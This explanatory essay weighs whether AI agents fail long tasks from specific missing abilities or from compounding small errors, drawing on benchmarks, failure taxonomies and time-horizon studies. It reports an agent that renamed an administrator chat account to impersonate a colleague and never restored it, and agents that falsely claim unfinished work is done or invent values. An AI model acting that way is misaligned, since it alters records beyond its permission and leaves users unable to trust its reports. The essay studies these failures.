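# Why AI agents fail: specific missing abilities or general unreliability

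## What a failed agent run looks like and how it is classified

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. People use agents to write software, search the web, operate computer programs and answer customers. Agents still fail many long tasks, and researchers explain these failures in two ways. One explanation is that agents lack a few particular abilities, such as planning ahead or remembering what has happened, and so fail tasks that need them. The other is that agents can carry out every kind of step but occasionally make mistakes on any of them, and these mistakes compound over a long task.

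*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account in the chat, and it used the user administration page to rename that account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and had not restored the account's original name.

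*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the simulated company, mentions what looks like the same shortcut. In its version, the agent could not find the right person in the chat and renamed another user. The two accounts differ on whose name changed, but in both the agent altered the company's records instead of finding the person it needed.

### The agent, its harness and its loop

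The simulated company is a benchmark, a fixed set of 175 tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It has its own websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and colleagues played by a language model. Each task has checkpoints worth points. An agent that passes every checkpoint in a task gets full marks. Otherwise, its score is half the percentage of points it earned. In one example, an agent updated a project schedule, notified the right people and copied a repository, but could not run the script that came next. It earned 4 of 8 points, so it scored 25%.

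The best model that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, but the newest ones still fail a large share of difficult work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) has 48 tasks, each of which starts from a research code repository with one paper's contribution deleted. The deleted code is the standard the agent has to meet. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58% of its runs. On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed.

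Claude Code is an example of a harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, stores its state and determines when it stops. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent's score always measures the model and the harness together. Some apparent weaknesses of a model are therefore weaknesses of its harness. For example, the simulated company's file-sharing site shows a welcome popup that covers the page. Agents using OpenHands, a harness that presents web pages to the model as text, got stuck because they failed to click the button that closes the popup. Agents using OWL RolePlay, a harness that works from the page's visual appearance, had less trouble with the popup, but they got lost more easily in complicated pages and clicked on the wrong things more often.

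Both harnesses run the model in a loop. In OpenHands, each step begins with a prompt that contains the history of the run and the latest observation, which is whatever the last action returned, such as the output of a command, the result of a program, or a snapshot of a web page. The model generates the next action, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation.

We can divide an agent's work into five jobs: planning what to do, acting, observing the result, remembering what has happened and checking whether the work is right. In OpenHands, a single call to the model plans, picks the action and does any checking, and the memory is mostly the history in the prompt. Other agents have separate components. Those in *AgentDebug*, for example, have distinct modules for planning, memory, reflection and tool use. So when an analyst blames "memory" for a failure, they may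 mean that a memory component broke, or only that the model did a poor job of remembering.

A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and what came back. The trajectory of the Alex Turner run has 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues remark that no single step in the trajectory is a familiar model error and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. That seems only partly right, because sending a message to the wrong person is an ordinary slip that people make too. The slip became a failed run because the agent did nothing about it in the 81 turns that followed.

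### Four families of failure label

Analysts who want to know why agents fail read many trajectories and give each failed one a failure label, a category such as "planning error". Sometimes people do the reading. For *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), annotators went through 104 failures from 204 runs and discussed their categories until they agreed. Often a language model does it instead. In the main part of their study, an unreviewed preprint, Wang and colleagues had instances of Claude annotate 95 failed runs, and they have no measure yet of how far human annotators would agree. (The Alex Turner run is not one of the 95; they use it only to illustrate their method.)

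Many of the labels in use belong to four families. The first is the planning error, a bad choice of what to do or in what order. The agent may break the task into the wrong parts or follow a strategy that cannot reach the goal. *BenchTrace* (2026) describes an agent that moves back and forth between the same two locations because it never adopts a workable way of exploring.

In a tool-use error, the agent picks the wrong tool, calls the right one incorrectly or misreads the result. *MemGen* (2025) separates calls that the software cannot parse from errors that arise after a call has gone through. Errors of the second kind can be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed a tool the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

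Memory errors involve information from earlier in the run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) links them to difficulty retaining intermediate results over a long run, as when an agent running a simulated vending business loses track of its orders. Information can also still be readable in the agent's input but have no effect on what the agent does next.

A verification error occurs when the agent accepts a result without checking it, or checks it badly. In one run that Wang and colleagues collected, the verification agent noted that a set of distances to nearby gyms was "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

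All four labels fit the Alex Turner run. An analyst could call it a planning error, since the agent renamed an account when it could have searched the staff directory, and had no alternative ready when no answer came. It is also a tool-use error, because the agent gave the chat tool the wrong recipient. It is arguably a memory error, since the agent worked for 81 turns on the false premise that Alex had received the question, although two observations in the log contained evidence against it. And it is clearly a verification error, because the agent never confirmed who had received the message or considered whether to keep waiting.

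The label depends partly on which part of the run the analyst looks at. Wang and colleagues look for the origin error, the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. They place it at the decision to rename the account, which suggests a planning failure. Other analysts mark the decisive step, the step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In this run that could well be the message, which would make tool use the natural label. If the agent had sent its question to the real Alex, it might have received an answer and finished the task, even with the oddly named account left behind. *Aegis* (2025) assigns the label to the first subtask that failed, ignoring mistakes that the agent repaired without harming the outcome. Here that subtask is presumably getting the repository's location from Alex, which includes both the renaming and the message.

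One run often gets several labels. When Wang and colleagues applied MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, to their own sample, they assigned an average of 2.9 modes per run. Labelling schemes also disagree about which family a failure belongs to. Stopping too early is a planning error in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) but a verification error in MAST, and two of the three "planning errors" in *PreFlect* (2026) are failures to check something. Some schemes use different families altogether, such as reasoning, control flow and action in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), or reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution in *TRAIL* (2025).

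The four families do not cover everything that can go wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts the failures in 27 earlier papers into six clusters. Three resemble the families above: faulty tool calls, planning failures, and declining performance as the agent's context fills up over a long task. The other three cover coordination between agents, safety and security, and faults in the measurement itself.

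### Two explanations and what each predicts

Either view of agent failure can explain the Alex Turner run. The agent may have lacked an ability, such as confirming that a message has reached the right person, in which case it would fail in much the same way on any task that required that ability. Or it may handle such things well most of the time and have made a bad choice here that it could equally have made elsewhere. One run cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in what we should expect across many runs.

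The two explanations predict different distributions of failures. If agents lack a few abilities, most failures should fall under a few labels. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, takes this framing and analyses around 10,000 trajectories from seven models to find out which abilities are lacking when agents fail. If unreliability is diffuse instead, errors should turn up in every kind of step, roughly in proportion to how often the agent takes that kind of step and how hard it is.

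In some published counts, failures seem concentrated in a few categories. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, planning errors account for 65% of GPT-4o-mini's 1,145 failed runs, and memory limitations for another 18%. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the label "planning error" is broad enough to cover failures with many different causes. Concentration is stronger evidence for a missing ability when the label is narrow enough to identify something a developer could build or train.

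The two views also imply different results when an agent repeats a task. An agent that lacks an ability should fail the same tasks every time. Diffuse errors occur in different places on each attempt, so the agent may fail a task once and succeed on the next try. If someone had run the Alex Turner task ten times, ten renamed accounts would suggest a missing ability, whereas one renamed account and nine ordinary directory searches would suggest an unreliable agent.

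An average score does not show this difference. If an agent has a 75% chance of passing each task, and its attempts are independent, the probability that it passes a given task three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic uses this example to explain pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If the agent instead always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, its average score is still 75%, but it passes 75% of the tasks on all three attempts, and would do the same with thirty.

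Real agents will usually fall in between, because some tasks are harder than others. A task that no agent ever passes may also be broken. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the usual reason is a fault in the task or its scoring. The 16 tasks in *FrontierCS 2* that every agent failed are therefore hard to interpret. Each agent also had only one run per task, so the result cannot distinguish an agent that would always fail from one that would pass on a second try.

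The two explanations differ most clearly in what should happen when someone supplies the supposedly missing ability, for example by giving the agent a perfect plan or a tool that confirms the recipient of every message. If the lack of that ability caused most of the failures, success should rise steeply. If errors occur equally often in ten different kinds of step, perfecting one kind removes only about a tenth of the errors, and most long tasks still fail for other reasons. Failures would then fall substantially only as the agent got better at every kind of step.

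A mixture of the two is probably closer to the truth than either alone. An agent could lack an ability that some tasks need and slip at random on the others. It could also have an ability but use it only some of the time, which would look like a missing ability in one trajectory and bad luck in the next. Or random slips might do lasting harm only because the agent lacks the ability to notice them, so both together cause the failure. The Alex Turner run fits this last description fairly well, since almost any check on who had received the message would have exposed the mistake.

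Why agents fail affects whether their performance could improve suddenly. If many tasks fail for lack of the same ability, a developer who found a way to add it could turn many failures into successes in a single model release. If agents make mistakes in everything they do, no single addition would have that effect, and progress would depend on making the whole system more accurate.

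## The case that agents lack a few specific abilities

People who read many failed runs keep finding the same faults. An agent ignores a condition the user set at the start, repeats a click that has already failed, or reports success on an unfinished job. Many researchers take this as a sign that agents lack particular abilities that developers could add one at a time. The organisers of *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a 2026 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, work from this idea. They want researchers to define each failure exactly, find the smallest set-up that reliably triggers it, and offer a fix that others can verify.

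### Lengthening tasks that agents can already do

HORIZON, the benchmark behind *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, gives some of the most direct evidence for this view. Its researchers took short tasks, lengthened them in controlled steps and labelled what went wrong. The tasks involve websites, an operating system's command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For the websites and the command line, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run, so that later failures would reflect the added length. But a single pass does not prove that an agent can do a task reliably, so some of the later failures may reflect unreliability that was already present on the short tasks.

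The intrinsic horizon, H*, measures a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, from the first search to the checkout, even if an agent wastes many clicks.

The researchers lengthen a task in one of two ways. The first is to add steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as one or two extra permission checks on the command line, or two or three extra filters in a database query. The horizon then becomes H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s), where s is the extension level and Δ(s) grows with s. The second is to join s separate tasks into one, which gives H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s). The term ε(s), which is never negative, covers the work of handling several goals at once, such as checking that stacking two cubes has not displaced a cylinder.

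They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each level. They report that in every domain, success holds up or declines gently at first and then drops sharply. The drop comes much sooner on websites and with robot arms than on the command line and in databases, so they describe a region where agents break down rather than one critical length. A constant chance of error at each step would instead cause the largest loss at the beginning and smaller losses after it. The observed pattern looks more like a limit on what the agent can keep track of.

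The robot-arm results are the best support for this reading. The GPT-5 model completed 93% of the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the researchers lengthened them. Claude fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Suppose the four levels consist of one, two, three and four short tasks. If the GPT-5 model had kept its 93% success rate on each part, it would have completed about 86%, 79% and 74% of the longer tasks. It did far worse, so the longer tasks must require something that the short ones do not. In one published transcript, the agent picks up a cube, moves to a second cube while still holding the first, and tries to grasp again with a full gripper. This suggests that the extra requirement could be remembering to put down one cube before grasping another, which a task with only one cube does not test.

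### What the HORIZON labels show

The researchers had a language model sort each failed run by cause into one of seven categories, after two experts labelling the same 40 failures had agreed fairly well. An environment error means that something in the outside system changed or broke and the agent did not cope, often because it did not notice. An instruction error means that the instruction was unclear or the agent missed part of it. The planning category covers bad plans and badly chosen actions. A false assumption is a guess that the agent treats as a fact, and history error accumulation means that the agent keeps building on an early mistake. The last two categories concern memory. Memory limitation means that information has dropped out of the agent's input. In catastrophic forgetting, the information is often still there but the agent stops acting on it, as when it filters a shop's listings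 for new items and later puts a refurbished one in the basket.

| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Other large categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24% | 75% | Environment 11%, memory limitation 6% |
| Command line | 2,146 | 40% | 37% | Instruction 26%, environment 17%, memory limitation 15% |
| Databases | 84 | 37% | 79% | False assumption 8% |
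| Robot arms | 135 | 42% | 95% | None |

Planning errors are the largest category in every domain. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, and that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix them. They recommend agents that plan at several levels, check and repair the plan while carrying it out, and revisit earlier constraints.

This conclusion has more support for planning than for memory, but the planning category is very broad. It includes syntax errors and wrong command options, which would count as tool-use errors in many other schemes. In the robot domain, 95% of failures are planning errors, which is hardly surprising because the agent only writes a plan in advance, which the simulator then executes. The overall share of planning errors among the 1,995 failures is also uncertain. The breakdown by domain implies about 51%, while the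 breakdown by model implies about 57%, although both cover the same runs.

Memory limitation accounts for 18% of the GPT model's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together account for only 2.5% of the GPT model's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, although the researchers call catastrophic forgetting a dominant bottleneck.

The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested. One figure caption names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the text gives the same success rates for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The text is probably right, because the description of the experiment mentions only the newer pair. If so, the 1,145 failures attributed to GPT-4o-mini came from GPT-5-mini.

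One of HORIZON's main claims is that the mix of failures changes with task length, but the published data do not show this. The appendices break failures down by domain, by model, and by the two together, but not by extension level. The researchers classified memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and history error accumulation in advance as faults of long tasks, but history error accumulation appeared in only 0.1% of command-line failures and in no other domain. HORIZON shows that longer tasks fail more often and that planning errors are the most common label, but not whether planning errors make up a larger share of failures as tasks get longer.

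The argument about stronger models is even weaker. It relies partly on the two models' success rates converging on long tasks, but any two success rates converge as both approach zero. Also, neither model was the strongest of its time. A much better model might break down in the same way, or only later.

The two models' failures on command-line tasks support the missing-ability view better than the totals do. Planning errors account for 58% of the GPT model's failures and memory limitations for 25%, while Claude's failures are mostly environment errors (44%) and instruction errors (23%). If unreliability were diffuse, we would expect two models doing the same kind of work to fail in similar ways. The difference suggests that each model has its own weaknesses, but also that no single missing ability explains the failures of both.

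### The same faults across models and benchmarks

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues looked for recurring faults across a wider range of models, from Qwen3 models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5. They used trajectories from four benchmarks: τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and two tests of tool use, BFCL v4 and ACEBench. They divided failures into errors in planning and acting, in monitoring, and in evaluating the outcome, then matched each type of failure to a skill, such as self-correction, keeping track of the current state, or following a policy.

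Researchers on one project called TRACE found that certain failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, and they attribute these patterns to weak abilities. They want training methods that give agents feedback on each step so that those abilities improve. *TRACE: Capability-Targeted Agentic Training*, from a separate Stanford project, starts from the same premise that weak abilities cause the failures.

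When the same failure patterns recur across benchmarks and companies, a quirk in one benchmark or in one company's training cannot explain them. But recurrence does not show how many failures each pattern accounts for, because a pattern can appear everywhere and still be rare. Some of the skills are also very general. An agent that was poor at self-correction would leave errors uncorrected in almost every kind of step, so its failures could look much like general unreliability.

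Albayaydh and colleagues make a related case from the published literature. They grouped more than sixty error categories into six clusters, and several faults came up repeatedly. When a user leaves out information that a tool needs, agents tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. On long web tasks, agents lose track of the objective and get stuck in loops, even when the relevant information is still in their input. In one study the paper cites, success fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a longer history.

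Agents often handle the parts of a task but fail the whole, and this is the pattern that most favours the missing-ability view. Albayaydh and colleagues' clearest example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that added formal verifiers and critics reached about 65%. Satisfying many constraints together might therefore be a separate ability that GPT-4 lacked.

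To establish that agents lack a separate ability to combine the parts of a task, researchers need to show that agents do worse on the whole task than their performance on the parts would predict, as the HORIZON robot results appear to. A large gap between performance on the parts and on the whole is not enough. An agent that met each of ten constraints 60% of the time, independently, would meet all ten in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its plans, even if it had no special difficulty combining them.

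The same failures also recur in this literature partly because of how Albayaydh and colleagues selected papers. They included a paper only if it analysed errors quantitatively, proposed a taxonomy of failures, or examined whether a benchmark was valid. These criteria favour papers that sort failures into types, and merging sixty types into six makes them look more alike. But several groups independently arrived at overlapping categories, so the faults are unlikely to be one team's invention. Uneven progress also fits the view that agents lack specific abilities. Models have become good at choosing the right tool for a single request, which developers have trained them to do, but they remain much weaker at keeping track of a situation over many turns.

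More recent models have a narrower fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 of them, and 36% of the failures were false successes, in which the agent claims to have finished a job that it hasn't. Another 44% were honest failures, and the remaining 20% were ambiguous. False success is a much more specific fault than "planning error", and a developer could plausibly train against it.

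But the rate varies widely with the kind of work. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. An agent that could not recognise an unfinished job should make false claims in all three. More likely, these models can often recognise one, but something about the airline and retail tasks makes them less likely to do so or gives them less evidence.

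### Long-term memory as the empty entry

The most explicit claim about a missing ability is about AI models in general rather than transcripts of failed agents. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how close a model comes, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on test results. They divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and score models on tasks based on human psychological tests.

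GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and 6 for hearing. It earned 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving stored knowledge, and 3 for speed. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

The storage tests measure whether a model can learn something and still have it later. A tester might ask the model for the name of a person it met yesterday, or for a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of this ability perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model without it has to relearn the context in every interaction. They also argue that developers conceal the problem with workarounds they call "capability contortions". For example, a developer can put an entire codebase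 into the model's input, so that working memory replaces long-term memory. In their view, this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

The storage score stayed at zero even though the total score more than doubled between the two models. But GPT-5 also scores below half marks on four other abilities, and two of those, speed and retrieval, did not improve either.

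The claim that storage is a bottleneck rests on an analogy, not on the scoring method. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power however good the others are. But the total score is a plain sum, so perfect storage would add 10 points and take GPT-5 from 57% to 67%. Raising any other ability from zero to full marks would add the same amount. The researchers recognise this mismatch and warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would still be severely limited. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

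Reynolds (2025), in a reply titled *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed gains 9 points even if it scores zero on memory storage, and Reynolds doubts that we should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. Another reply, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), replaces the plain average with others, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so one score near zero pulls the whole result towards zero. GPT-5's working memory score, for instance, falls from 43.8% under the plain average to 1.9%, because the model scored zero on the auditory part. This method assumes that abilities limit one another, as in the engine analogy. It can be used to estimate how much a zero score would matter if that assumption is right, but not to test the assumption.

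The missing memory in these papers also differs from the memory failures in HORIZON. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on what a model retains across days and sessions, while HORIZON's memory labels apply within a single run, such as a web task that ends after 60 steps. Lacking long-term storage could well stop an agent from doing a job that lasts weeks, but it explains little about failures on tasks that take less than an hour.

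### From a frequent label to a bottleneck

Researchers who study agent transcripts often argue that because most failures have a certain label, such as "planning error", the matching ability is the bottleneck, and improving it would raise the success rate substantially. This conclusion follows only if several other premises are also true.

A failure label points to a specific missing ability only if it stands for a single ability. HORIZON's planning category covers both an agent that deletes a backup before finishing the data transfer and one that mistypes a command while following a sound plan. Better planning would help only the first agent.

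A fault that appears in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST taxonomy to both successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs might have blamed repetition, though some of it may just be part of exploring. Failures to verify did predict that a run would fail. Stopping an agent from falsely claiming that it changed a customer's flight raises its success rate only if the agent then goes back and changes the flight.

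Even a real cause of failure may not be the only one. A run that stops at a planning error never reaches the later steps, which can also go wrong. Agents completed 36% of all HORIZON runs. If every run with a planning label had succeeded, the rate would have risen to around 70%. If half of those runs had still failed for some other reason, it would have reached only about 53%.

A developer must also be able to improve the ability separately. If better planning requires training a stronger model, then tool use, memory and checking will probably improve too. Planning errors could be the most common failures both before and after the stronger model is trained, even if poor planning was never what held the agent back.

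The inference also holds only if the errors are frequent relative to the agent's opportunities to make them. Suppose a task requires 40 planning decisions, which the agent gets wrong 1% of the time, and two calls to an awkward tool, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. On average, it will make 0.4 planning errors and 0.2 tool errors per task. Planning errors will be twice as common, even though the agent's error rate is ten times lower for planning. Planning would be a practical bottleneck, since improving it would help more than improving tool use. But the agent would not lack the ability to plan, since it already gets 99% of its planning decisions right. It would need to plan more reliably, with an accuracy of 99.9%.

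## The case that agents are generally unreliable and errors compound

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can still fail most long tasks. Its chance of getting two steps right in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and its chance of getting ten right is about 90%. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^N. Wang and colleagues note that when p = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps. The failed runs might each contain a different mistake, without showing any kind of step that the agent cannot do.

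The formula makes three assumptions. The first is that all steps are equally difficult. This makes little difference, because when steps differ, the success rate is just the product of their separate probabilities. The second is that steps are independent, so an agent that has just made a mistake is no more likely to make another. The third, which matters a lot, is that the agent never recovers, so one error ruins the task. If the agent repaired half of its errors in time, its effective error rate would be 0.5% instead of 1%, and its success rate would stay above one half for about 138 steps instead of 69.

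Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length H of the longest task that an agent with step accuracy p can complete at a success rate s, H = ln(s) / ln(p). When s is 50% and p is close to 100%, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task from 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks therefore make progress look slower than it is. To keep doubling the length of its tasks, an agent would need a step accuracy of 50%, then 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, with a smaller gain each time.

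Small gains in per-step accuracy could sharply improve performance on long tasks without any new ability. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

But errors can compound even if they all occur in one kind of step. Suppose that one step in ten is a check, which the agent gets right 90% of the time, and that it never errs on anything else. It would complete 35% of 100-step tasks, while an agent with 99% accuracy on every step would complete 37%. Success would fall with task length in almost the same way for both. But perfect checking would raise the first agent's success rate to 100% and the second's only to 40%. A curve of success against task length can therefore show that errors compound, but not whether they come from one weak ability.

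### Time horizons and half-lives

The steps needed for a realistic task are hard to count, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Others, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, take hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, then ran each agent about eight times per task.

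"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" fitted the curve P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)) to each agent's results. Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes people an hour, however long the agent itself takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

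The curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered an explanation from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given that the run has not failed so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon as its half-life:

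S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the p^N formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. How the work is divided makes no difference, so one 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

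Ord drew these curves, which have one adjustable number instead of METR's two, over METR's data. He judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some models and worse for others. He acknowledged that he had not run a formal statistical test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

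For people, success seems to fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would succeed 25% of the time at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Ord gives the last two predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, apparently because he halved the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it, so the gap between people and a constant hazard is larger than he reports. One possible reason for the gap is that people are better at repairing failed parts of a task. Another is that the human curve combines people of different abilities, and the most able account for most of the successes on long tasks.

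### Predicted and measured horizons

The half-life formula predicts how much the horizon shrinks when we require a higher success rate. Setting S(t) = s gives t = h × log₂(1/s), which yields these horizons.

| Success rate required | Predicted horizon | For a half-life of 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | 59 minutes |
| 80% | h/3.1 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | h/6.6 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | h/69 | 51 seconds |

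METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life formula's prediction of 19 minutes, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the formula predicts 3.1 times. If the formula were right and the noise random, some models' ratios should have been below 3.1. However, the models all attempted the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks could have pushed all the ratios in the same direction.

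The gap was much wider for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the model should have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. If the half-life is set to match the 27-minute result, the model should have completed only 9% of tasks lasting nearly five hours rather than 50%.

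The 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain because the suite had few long tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, though even the lower bound is about four times the 80% horizon. METR (2026) later measured the model again on a larger suite of 228 tasks, which increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve instead of measuring them separately, so a large ratio between them means that success declines gradually across a wide range of task lengths.

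A single constant hazard rate for all tasks does not fit these results, but errors could still compound at a constant rate within each task if the rate differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks at every length and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.7. The hard tasks bring overall success below 80% early, while the easy ones slow its decline later. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and Kwa and colleagues found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. Ord later replaced the constant hazard with a declining one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, although Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same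 curve.

Missing abilities could explain some of the differences in hazard between tasks. A task that needs an ability the agent lacks would have a very high hazard, but so would a task with a greater number of difficult steps per minute of human work. The time-horizon curve does not distinguish the two cases.

The predicted 99% horizons are even less certain. METR didn't have enough data to measure 95% horizons confidently, and Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR's results are therefore weak evidence about how long a task an agent can do almost without fail.

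### Failures when the plan is supplied

Realistic long tasks may require planning or knowledge that short ones do not, so lower success on longer tasks does not prove that small errors are compounding. To remove this complication, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The model was given the plan, as the sequence of words, and the knowledge, as the dictionary, so it only had to carry out the steps.

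The main experiment used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models stayed above half for longer, even though the smaller ones already have the knowledge the task needs.

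This result strongly supports the view that models can fail at long tasks even when they don't fail at planning. It also shows why the simple formula is wrong for these models, since their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

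The researchers considered two reasons the models might do worse over time: their input grows longer, and it contains their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two effects, they replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a history of wrong answers makes another wrong answer likely.

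Model size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the number of errors in the history rose.

### What dependent errors do to the formula

Self-conditioning contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, but it does not change the chance of a run with no errors at all. That chance depends only on how accurate the model is while its history is still correct:

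P(no errors) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × …

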